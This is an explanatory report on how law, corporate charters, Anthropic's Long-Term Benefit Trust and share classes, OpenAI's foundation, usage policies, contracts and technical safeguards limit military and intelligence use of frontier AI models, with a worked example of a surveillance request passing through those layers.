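# How AI labs' corporate governance and usage policies limit military and government use

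## What stands between an AI lab's models and a military customer?

General-purpose AI models can summarise documents, write software, translate and plan. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, sell them to armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to businesses and the public. In the United States the main military customer is the Pentagon, which has used the name Department of War instead of Department of Defense since September 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both supplied it, but they have also tried to prohibit some uses, above all mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without a human decision.

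Limits on military use of an AI lab's models are set in law, the company's founding documents, its rules for electing directors, its published policies, individual contracts and software. Some would take an act of Congress to change, while an engineer could alter others in an afternoon.

### What each side wants

The plainest account of the military's demand for AI is a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to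 commercial models at every level of classification. GenAI.mil launched with Google's Gemini, and Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would follow, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* reports that defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and simulation.

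Hegseth also wanted the newest models within 30 days of their public release and "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such an all-lawful-uses term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. The memorandum justifies these demands on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

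The labs have their own reasons to sell. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the US military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting them. It also says the company wanted to calm relations between the department and the labs after Anthropic refused the department's terms. A contract also brings influence. OpenAI expected to join a working group in which the department, the labs and the cloud providers would discuss privacy and new AI capabilities. Anthropic presents itself as a supporter of American defence and was the first frontier lab to deploy models on classified government networks.

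OpenAI did not list money among its reasons, but money is hard to ignore. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures cover all its customers, so they give little indication of the military share. Still, a company with commitments that large has an obvious reason to want large, long-term customers.

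### The layers of limits

The table lists the layers roughly from hardest to easiest to change. The entries for the middle layers describe Anthropic's arrangements, which differ in detail from those of other labs.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Congress; the president or the department alone for executive orders and directives | Courts, Congress, watchdogs inside government |
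| Charter | The company's board and stockholders | Board and stockholders together | Stockholders, through the courts |
| Special shares or a controlling foundation | Board and stockholders, through the charter | Board and stockholders, in some cases only with the holder's consent | The trustees or foundation, by electing and removing directors |
| Board | The directors, by resolution | The directors, or whoever elects new ones | The directors, who can overrule or dismiss executives |
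| Safety framework | Management | The board, after consulting the trust | The lab itself, with some outside review |
| Usage policy | Management | Management | The lab's own staff, by restricting or ending access |
| Contract | Lab and agency | Lab and agency together | Either party, by ending the contract or going to court |
| Technical safeguards | The lab's engineers | The lab's engineers, unless a contract ties their hands | Software, and the staff who watch it |

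**Statute.** OpenAI's contract lists the main legal authorities on surveillance and weapons. They include the Fourth Amendment (which bars unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities, and the department's own Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. These do not all belong at the top of the table. Amending FISA takes an act of Congress, but a president can replace an executive order without Congress, and the department can rewrite its own directive. So under a term that allows all lawful uses, the customer partly controls what counts as lawful. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so loosening those rules later would not loosen the contract.

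**Charter.** The charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rights. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good. Amending a Delaware charter generally takes separate votes by the board and the stockholders, which is hard for an outsider to win but fairly easy for insiders who agree. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) noted one amendment in the weeks before the filing and expected another before the share sale closed.

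**Special shares or a controlling foundation.** A charter can give one holder the power to choose directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds the single share of Class T stock, which elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation similarly appoints the directors of the for-profit company. Observers dispute how firmly these arrangements bind. loops read the charter in force before the share sale as requiring both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes to convert the Class T stock into ordinary stock. Mowshowitz concluded from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

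**Board.** Directors can reject a contract, order management to renegotiate it, or replace the chief executive, but a new board majority can reverse their decisions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

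A **safety framework** is a lab's published set of commitments on testing and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The policy has still been revised often, with nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions added checks. The April 2026 version, for example, allowed the trust to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

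**Usage policy.** A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the contract makes it binding. Anthropic revises its policy every year. The latest revision took effect on 12 November, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). A Safeguards Team looks for violations and can warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also allows government exceptions, which are written departures from the general rules for chosen government customers. The company may grant one if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate.

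**Contract.** A signed contract binds a lab more firmly than its usage policy does, because the lab can't change the contract alone. It is lower in the table because the two parties can change it very quickly if both agree. OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on 27 February 2026 and announced new language on domestic surveillance on 2 March.

**Technical safeguards** include a model's trained tendency to refuse some requests, and classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Where the model runs also matters. OpenAI supplies the department only through the cloud, on systems where it operates and updates the safeguards itself, and keeps its models off "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this lets it check independently that the department respects its limits. Engineers can tighten or relax technical safeguards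 without asking shareholders, which makes this layer the quickest to change.

### Following one request through the layers

Suppose an agency has intercepted a large number of messages while watching foreign targets, but American citizens wrote or received some of them. Its analysts could never read them all, so the agency asks to have a model sort the messages by subject and urgency and pass the important ones to a human.

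The request must first satisfy the law. The Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333 affect whether the agency may collect such messages, how long it may keep them and when its staff may search them for an American's name. Their drafters had human readers and simple searches in mind. An agency that may lawfully have an analyst read the messages will argue, reasonably, that it may have a model read them too. But a model can read far more of them. Citizens' privacy has depended partly on the shortage of analysts, and a model removes that shortage without any change in the law. Under an all-lawful-uses term with no added restrictions, legality would be the only question to settle.

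The purpose in Anthropic's charter, the long-term benefit of humanity, is too general to determine which military or government work the company may take on. Directors could decide that sorting citizens' messages does not serve that purpose, or just as easily that detecting a foreign attack does. The trustees vote on directors but not on contracts, so they could respond only by changing the board, probably long after the work had begun.

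Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the framework. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines as harms on the order of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Message sorting falls well short of that, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy.

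The request's first specific obstacle is Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications, which extends to "analysis of previously collected data". The ban would rule out the request from an ordinary customer, but an intelligence agency can seek a government exception. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in 2025, allowed foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies but kept the ban on domestic surveillance. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* gave combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence campaigns as examples of permitted analysis. The agency's request touches both the exception and the ban, because its purpose is foreign intelligence but some of the material is domestic. Anthropic would weigh the agency's legal authority, the safeguards against misuse, the degree of democratic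 oversight and the agency's willingness to keep talking with the company. An outsider could not predict the decision from the published text.

Under OpenAI's contract, the result depends on which part of the Department of War is asking. The National Security Agency, which specialises in intercepting communications, belongs to the department and is the most likely owner of such a store. It would need a new agreement, because the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies will not use OpenAI's services under the existing one. For other parts of the department, the result depends on how the March amendment is read. It bars the department from having the system "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, which the parties understand to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". Officials could argue that their targets are foreign and that the Americans'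 messages were collected by accident. On that reading the contract permits the sorting, at least until someone asks the model to pull out everything written by a named American. An earlier clause rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but an agency with any internal rules could call its monitoring constrained.

OpenAI's classifiers and security-cleared engineers might catch a request about a named American. They would have more trouble with bulk sorting of messages, because the text of a message seldom shows its author's citizenship and almost never shows which legal authority an agency used to collect it.

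So the answer depends mostly on a discretionary exception to one company's usage policy and on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in another company's contract. Both are in the lower half of the table. Apart from the law, the layers that are hardest to change barely cover a question this specific, and the law leaves the agency considerable latitude.

### Two meanings of public investment

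If people inside a lab have this much discretion, it matters who can pressure them, including the lab's owners. "Public investment" in an AI lab can mean shares sold to the public or shares held by a government, and the two raise different problems.

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced a public offering of 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, with trading on the Nasdaq exchange due to start the next day. By the time the sale closed on 20 November, the banks running it had taken up their option on more shares, and Anthropic (2026) gave the total as 1.127 billion, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price. Each Class A share carries one vote, but Class A holders together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. Anthropic warned in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders, as Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reported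 in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They can still sell their shares, however. If they come to see a lost defence contract as a cost, the share price will fall, reducing the value of the stock that founders and employees own.

A government that held shares in a lab would be an owner as well as its customer and regulator. It might buy ordinary stock, which in Anthropic's case would give it one vote per share, like any other ordinary shareholder. Or it might negotiate its own special class of stock, as the trust and the co-founders have, with a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Such rights would let the government help choose or overrule the people who decide what its Department of War may do with the models.

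## What does public-benefit status require when a defence contract is on offer?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Delaware created the form in 2013 and governs it through eight sections of its corporation code. Those sections cover how directors weigh decisions, what they report to stockholders and who can sue them. None of them lists business that a PBC must accept or turn down.

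### What directors must weigh

Under § 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The section defines a benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its examples range from artistic benefits to technological ones. They do not include national defence, but the list is open-ended, so a missile manufacturer could probably become a PBC.

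Section 365 makes the board responsible for balancing the interests of stockholders, the people materially affected and the named benefit, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. With a defence contract, the financial interest is the easiest to assess because management can estimate the revenue. The people materially affected might include a civilian living near a target, an American whose messages are stored in an intelligence database, and a soldier who would be safer with quicker analysis. Their interests conflict, and the directors decide how much each one counts.

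A director who strikes a questionable balance is still protected in most cases. Under § 365(b), directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose management brings the board a draft contract with an all-lawful-uses term. To be informed, the directors would read the terms, ask what the models would do and how reliably, and take legal advice. To be disinterested, they could have no personal stake in the outcome. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, though a seat on the board of a competing contractor might. The sound-judgment requirement is very easy to meet, so informed and disinterested directors would have met their duties whichever way they voted.

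The directors would not have to explain the vote to the public either. Section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses the results. A lab could set an objective on military use and report its progress, but the law doesn't require it to. The company also doesn't have to publish the report or seek outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

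OpenAI has accepted a stricter reporting rule. It restructured in October 2025 after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits it to publish a report on its mission every year. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring.

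### What the two labs promised

Anthropic states its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A 2021 version promised to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to charter documents that the programmer Willison (2026) described on his blog.

Article III of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation adopts the mission of the nonprofit that controls the company as its purpose. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles rather than a legal charter, words that mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

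Neither purpose mentions armed forces, weapons, surveillance or governments. A board could justify accepting a defence contract by arguing that humanity is better off if democracies have the best AI, and that a careful lab supplying the Pentagon does more good than a careless one. It could justify refusing by arguing that today's models make too many mistakes to choose targets, or that mass surveillance harms the people AI is supposed to benefit. The word "humanity" may slightly favour refusal, since it includes the people on the other side of a war, though a board that accepted could answer that deterrence protects them as well.

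A stricter provision in OpenAI's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". If a defence contract raises such an issue, the directors should disregard the revenue, though they could still argue that the mission favours signing. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security issues". Not For Private Gain asked the company to reveal whether the nonprofit's safety committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract.

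A more detailed purpose clause would narrow these choices. Before the restructuring, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, published in Tech Policy Press, urged the company to define safe AGI and benefit to humanity in its new charter. A lab could go further and write in a ban on weapons that fire without a human decision. Directors would then have a specific commitment to weigh, and stockholders could cite it in court.

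### Who can sue, and for what

Under Section 367, stockholders who think a contract approved by Anthropic's board betrays the company's purpose can sue to enforce the board's balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If a PBC is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. In an ordinary Delaware company, the law sets no minimum holding for a derivative suit, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

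For a company as large as Anthropic, the dollar figure is the one that matters. At the offer price of $83, the calculation is:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, so plaintiffs need 24,097 shares.

A group of 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify. By contrast, 2% of the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering would be about 22.5 million shares, worth $1.87 billion, and 2% of the whole company would be more. The number of shares plaintiffs need depends on the market price on the day they sue. If the price doubled to $166, they would need 12,049.

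OpenAI is not listed, so its stockholders must meet the full 2%. *Not For Private Gain* put the value of the nonprofit's stake alone at close to $200 billion, so 2% of the company would be worth more than $4 billion. Only a very large investor, or a group of them, could bring a case.

Qualifying to sue is much easier than winning. The plaintiffs would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made an indefensible decision, not just that a different balance would have been wiser. The directors would have the same protection if other stockholders sued because the board had refused a lucrative contract.

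Directors are also unlikely to have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter shield directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under § 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither of those if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. The remaining remedy is a court order, which might declare that the board had breached its duty or block a contract until properly informed directors had reconsidered it. A judge seems very unlikely to rewrite a surveillance clause or order a lab to sign with the Pentagon.

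People outside the company can't use the statute. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A civilian injured in a strike that a model helped to plan, or an American whose messages a model had sorted, would therefore have no claim under PBC law. They might have claims under other laws, such as those on privacy or personal injury. An advocacy group with $2 million to spend could buy enough Anthropic stock to meet the threshold, but to bring a derivative suit it would need to have held stock when the board made its decision, not just bought it after reading about the contract.

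California's attorney general can take disputes over the state's agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which gives the public an indirect representative. That power comes from the state's supervision of charities. No charity controls Anthropic, so its PBC status alone gives state officials no similar agreement to enforce.

### What courts have done so far

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026. All three writers are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that worked on Anthropic's share filing. The case decided that day, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, did not involve AI. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025 and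 accepted $20 million in rescue financing from its two largest lenders. Their ownership rose from roughly 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) by Morris Nichols, a law firm that represented one of the lenders. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal.

In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they must balance other interests against the price. He then dismissed the claims under § 365(b). The stockholders had complained mainly about money, particularly whether the committee had looked hard enough for other offers, and had not challenged its balancing as a whole. Cook also suggested that courts might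 review sales of PBCs more strictly than § 365(b) implies. But, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, he did not apply this "PBC enhanced scrutiny", so what it requires is still unclear.

So the first court to consider the balancing duty used it to protect directors, and did not order anyone to do more for the public. The case is only modest evidence of what would happen to a lab, because nobody claimed that MPower had sacrificed its public benefit for money. A stockholder objecting to a defence contract would probably make that claim. Courts may not get many chances to decide it, since the law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that were trading on public markets or about to.

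### How a company can drop the status

PBC status used to be harder to change. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required special stockholder votes under § 363 for certain charter amendments and mergers. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) no longer includes that section, and general corporate law now applies. Stockholders can approve an amendment with a majority of the voting stock, unless the company's charter requires more.

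Under the default rule, the Anthropic co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote would be enough to approve a new purpose or an end to PBC status. The board would have to propose the change first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board's directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit must give written approval for any change to Article III, and must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a new mission. The notice gives the attorney general time to object or investigate, but not the power to veto the change.

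Elon Musk's xAI has already given up its public-benefit status under Nevada law. When Musk founded the company in 2023, its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", as reported in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, and Nevada required a yearly public report on that impact. The company dropped the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The news came out only in 2025, and as late as May of that year the company's lawyers were still calling it a public benefit corporation in a lawsuit. A private company whose owners agree can therefore end its benefit status without any public argument. A listed company would find it harder to do this quietly, because it has to put charter amendments to its stockholders.

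### Is permission worth having?

Critics say public benefit corporation (PBC) status mostly permits directors to consider the public interest rather than requiring them to, and Anthropic largely agrees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the form makes it "legally permissible" for directors to balance public interests against stockholder value, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. The company gives this as a reason for creating the trust. Not For Private Gain made a similar objection to OpenAI's restructuring plan, arguing that PBC directors have no duty to put the mission first unless the charter creates one.

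A board needs permission to turn down money, and public-benefit status can provide it. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. He said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. The board of a public benefit corporation could have given weight to its doubts about him.

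The example fits the sale of a company but applies only partly to a defence contract. Delaware courts already give ordinary directors wide latitude in choosing customers. A conventional company could refuse a Pentagon contract and defend the decision as good for its reputation or as a way to keep its engineers. PBC status helps most when directors have no such business case, or when the company is for sale. For example, two firms might bid for a lab, with the higher bidder planning to remove the lab's limits on surveillance. Directors of an ordinary company who had decided to sell would generally have to take the higher bid, while PBC directors could choose the lower one to keep the limits.

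Public-benefit status therefore allows directors to either accept or refuse a defence contract. It protects them only against their own stockholders, so they have no defence if a customer threatens to take its business elsewhere. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". Whether directors then refuse depends largely on who they are, and the PBC statute leaves their selection to each company's charter.

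## Who can overrule management on a defence contract?

Directors can stop a defence contract that management wants to sign, and whoever elects the directors can replace any who side with management. At Anthropic, a trust and seven co-founders divide the power to elect directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation elects all the directors, and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, two founders hold most of the votes.

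### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four directors through its single share of Class T stock, and stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to four seats since February 2026. One of the four needs further approval, so the trust may not be able to elect a majority alone. Its share carries no claim on profits and no general vote. The trust's main way of putting pressure on the company is its power to remove the directors it elects.

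The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but it had no working majority while it left one of its seats empty. In early October, loops listed three serving directors whom the trust had chosen: Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since the software executive Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the six had split evenly over a defence contract, the charter then in force would have let the chief executive break the tie.

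The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic went public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Neither is known for work on national security, but the other two trustees have close ties to the field, as Lichtenberg reported. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

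Half the serving trustees could therefore read a Pentagon contract with some idea of how the Pentagon works. It's much harder to guess which side they would take. Someone who has advised the government for years might spot a dangerous surveillance clause, or might think that a software supplier shouldn't question the armed forces' decisions. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

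Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before appointing one. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, KSL reported. She therefore learns in advance who is about to join the body that oversees the company's management, and has time to argue against the choice, though she can't veto it.

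The trustees may also know little about a contract they dislike. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the original arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees could request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic could withhold some of it, for example to protect a customer's confidential information. A contract with an intelligence agency would contain a lot of confidential information, and some of it would probably be classified, so only trustees with security clearances could see it.

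Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. loops gives two examples from the charter in force before the share sale: transferring a sufficiently capable model, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Renting a model to the Pentagon through the cloud probably does not count as transferring it, since Anthropic keeps the model, but giving the Pentagon a copy to run on its own computers might.

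Sources disagree about the trust's powers beyond choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's prospectus, filed four days later, gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if the trust's vetoes cover changes to the company's structure, such as the conversion of the trust's own share. A veto over sales to the government would be hard to reconcile with the prospectus.

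### The founders' share and the employees' votes

The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides most stockholder proposals. The seven members decide by majority how to cast it, so, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out, four of them are enough to decide.

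If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the votes of the Class A shares, the ordinary stock that the public can buy. Let *a* be the fraction of Class A votes in favour of a proposal. Total support, as a percentage of the general vote, is then:

- 50.1 + 49.9*a* if the founders vote in favour, so the proposal passes even if every other holder opposes it;
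- 49.9*a* if the founders vote against, so it fails even if every other holder supports it;
- 50.1*a* + 49.9*a* = 100*a* if the founders are deadlocked, so the Class A holders decide.

A proposal with 60% support among Class A holders would therefore get 60% overall in a deadlock. A deadlock can't happen if all seven members vote yes or no, but it could if one abstained or if departures left an even number of members.

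The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic. Together, the seven therefore own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them about 2%, but the Class F share would still have 50.1% of the vote.

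The share lapses when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining members can control the general vote, so two people could do so if membership fell to three. After the lapse, the board would divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover of the board harder. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

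The founders include Dario Amodei, who runs the company, and Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair. The founders' votes can therefore protect management's decision to sign a defence contract, or to refuse one when investors want the revenue. Class F would check the chief executive only if the founders split, and even then only over three seats.

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stockholders don't vote on contracts, so this would have to mean changing the trust's powers rather than reversing one of its decisions.

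Suppose the trustees replaced directors to stop a military contract, and the founders wanted to strip the trust of its board seats in response. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would have to win over the staff, who would have a formal vote in the dispute. This is unusual for a company of this size. Some employees joined Anthropic because of its limits and would probably vote against the founders. Others have most of their savings in its stock and might worry more about losing the government's business.

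### What changed after 2023

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023 and called the trust an experiment. The main features have since changed as follows.

| | 2023 design | After the share sale of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Five directors | Seven directors |
| Directors elected by the trust | One, rising to three | Four |
| Other directors | Elected by stockholders, with one seat for the newer investors | Elected by a general vote in which the founders have 50.1% |
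| Trustees | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson | Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs, one vacancy |
| Who can change the trust without its consent | A large enough supermajority of stockholders | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus |

Only one of the 2023 trustees had obvious defence connections: Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does a great deal of work for the Pentagon. Another trustee, Christiano, was an AI safety specialist who founded the Alignment Research Center. None of the four current trustees comes mainly from AI safety. The trust has gained board seats and military expertise but lost some of its expertise on how AI models can go wrong.

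The power to override the trust has moved from investors to insiders. Morley and colleagues described the old supermajority rule as a "failsafe" that protected stockholders if the trustees behaved badly. The required majority was to grow as the trust gained seats, and large outside investors would have had a lot of influence in such a vote. Following the share sale, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares, but both hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. Both companies sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so they have their own reasons to stay on good terms with it. Taking away their votes gives them one less way to press that interest on Anthropic's board, though they still supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

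In 2023, Anthropic expected the trust to deal with "long-range issues" and to stay out of its "ordinary commercial strategy". Its example of a proper concern was whether the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks. A defence contract could belong in either category. Selling a model that drafts supply orders for an air base is ordinary business, but trustees could reasonably see the sale of one that chooses targets without a human decision as their concern. Nothing in the trust's design stops them from choosing directors with such sales in mind.

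### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's structure is simpler. Since the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has owned 26% of the for-profit company, but it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. No other stockholder has a competing vote, so the foundation could change the board without other stockholders' support.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be overseeing their own decisions. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she said that for directors with both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

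Two of the foundation's directors don't sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. They can object, but they can't dismiss the company's directors unless the rest of the foundation's board agrees.

OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California records the foundation's power over directors. It also allows the Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of employees assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release it. The committee can overrule that decision without replacing anyone, a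 power that Anthropic's trust does not appear to have.

The foundation must notify California's attorney general before changing its mission. Signing a defence contract would not trigger this requirement, because a contract does not change the mission, at least formally.

### Does "safety and security" include military use?

OpenAI has not said whether a Pentagon contract is among the "safety and security issues" on which its directors must consider only the mission.

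Authority over safety and security, read broadly, covers most military work. Safety is at stake because a model that misidentifies a target can kill people. A model on a classified network is also a security problem, since it is an obvious target for foreign spies. OpenAI's defence of its Pentagon contract relies on safeguards that it runs itself, so a decision about those safeguards looks very much like a decision about safety.

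The narrower reading defines "safety" and "security" by the committee's work, which covers safety procedures, risk thresholds and the release of models. On this reading, "safety" means preventing a model from causing serious harm through its capabilities or mistakes, and "security" means protecting it from theft and misuse. Whether the government should use a reliable model to watch its own citizens would be a question about civil liberties rather than safety, because the model could help to do something wrong even while working as its engineers intended.

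The narrow reading seems closer to how AI labs use these words, but it would still cover part of a military contract. The reliability of a model in a weapon would count as a safety issue. Bulk surveillance probably would not, unless the directors treated it as misuse, even though it is one of the two uses the labs have tried hardest to prohibit.

A broad reading would not determine the vote either, since directors could still decide that signing serves the mission. They also initially choose which reading to apply. California could challenge that choice, though a judge might be reluctant to decide what "security" means in a contract with the Department of War.

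### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

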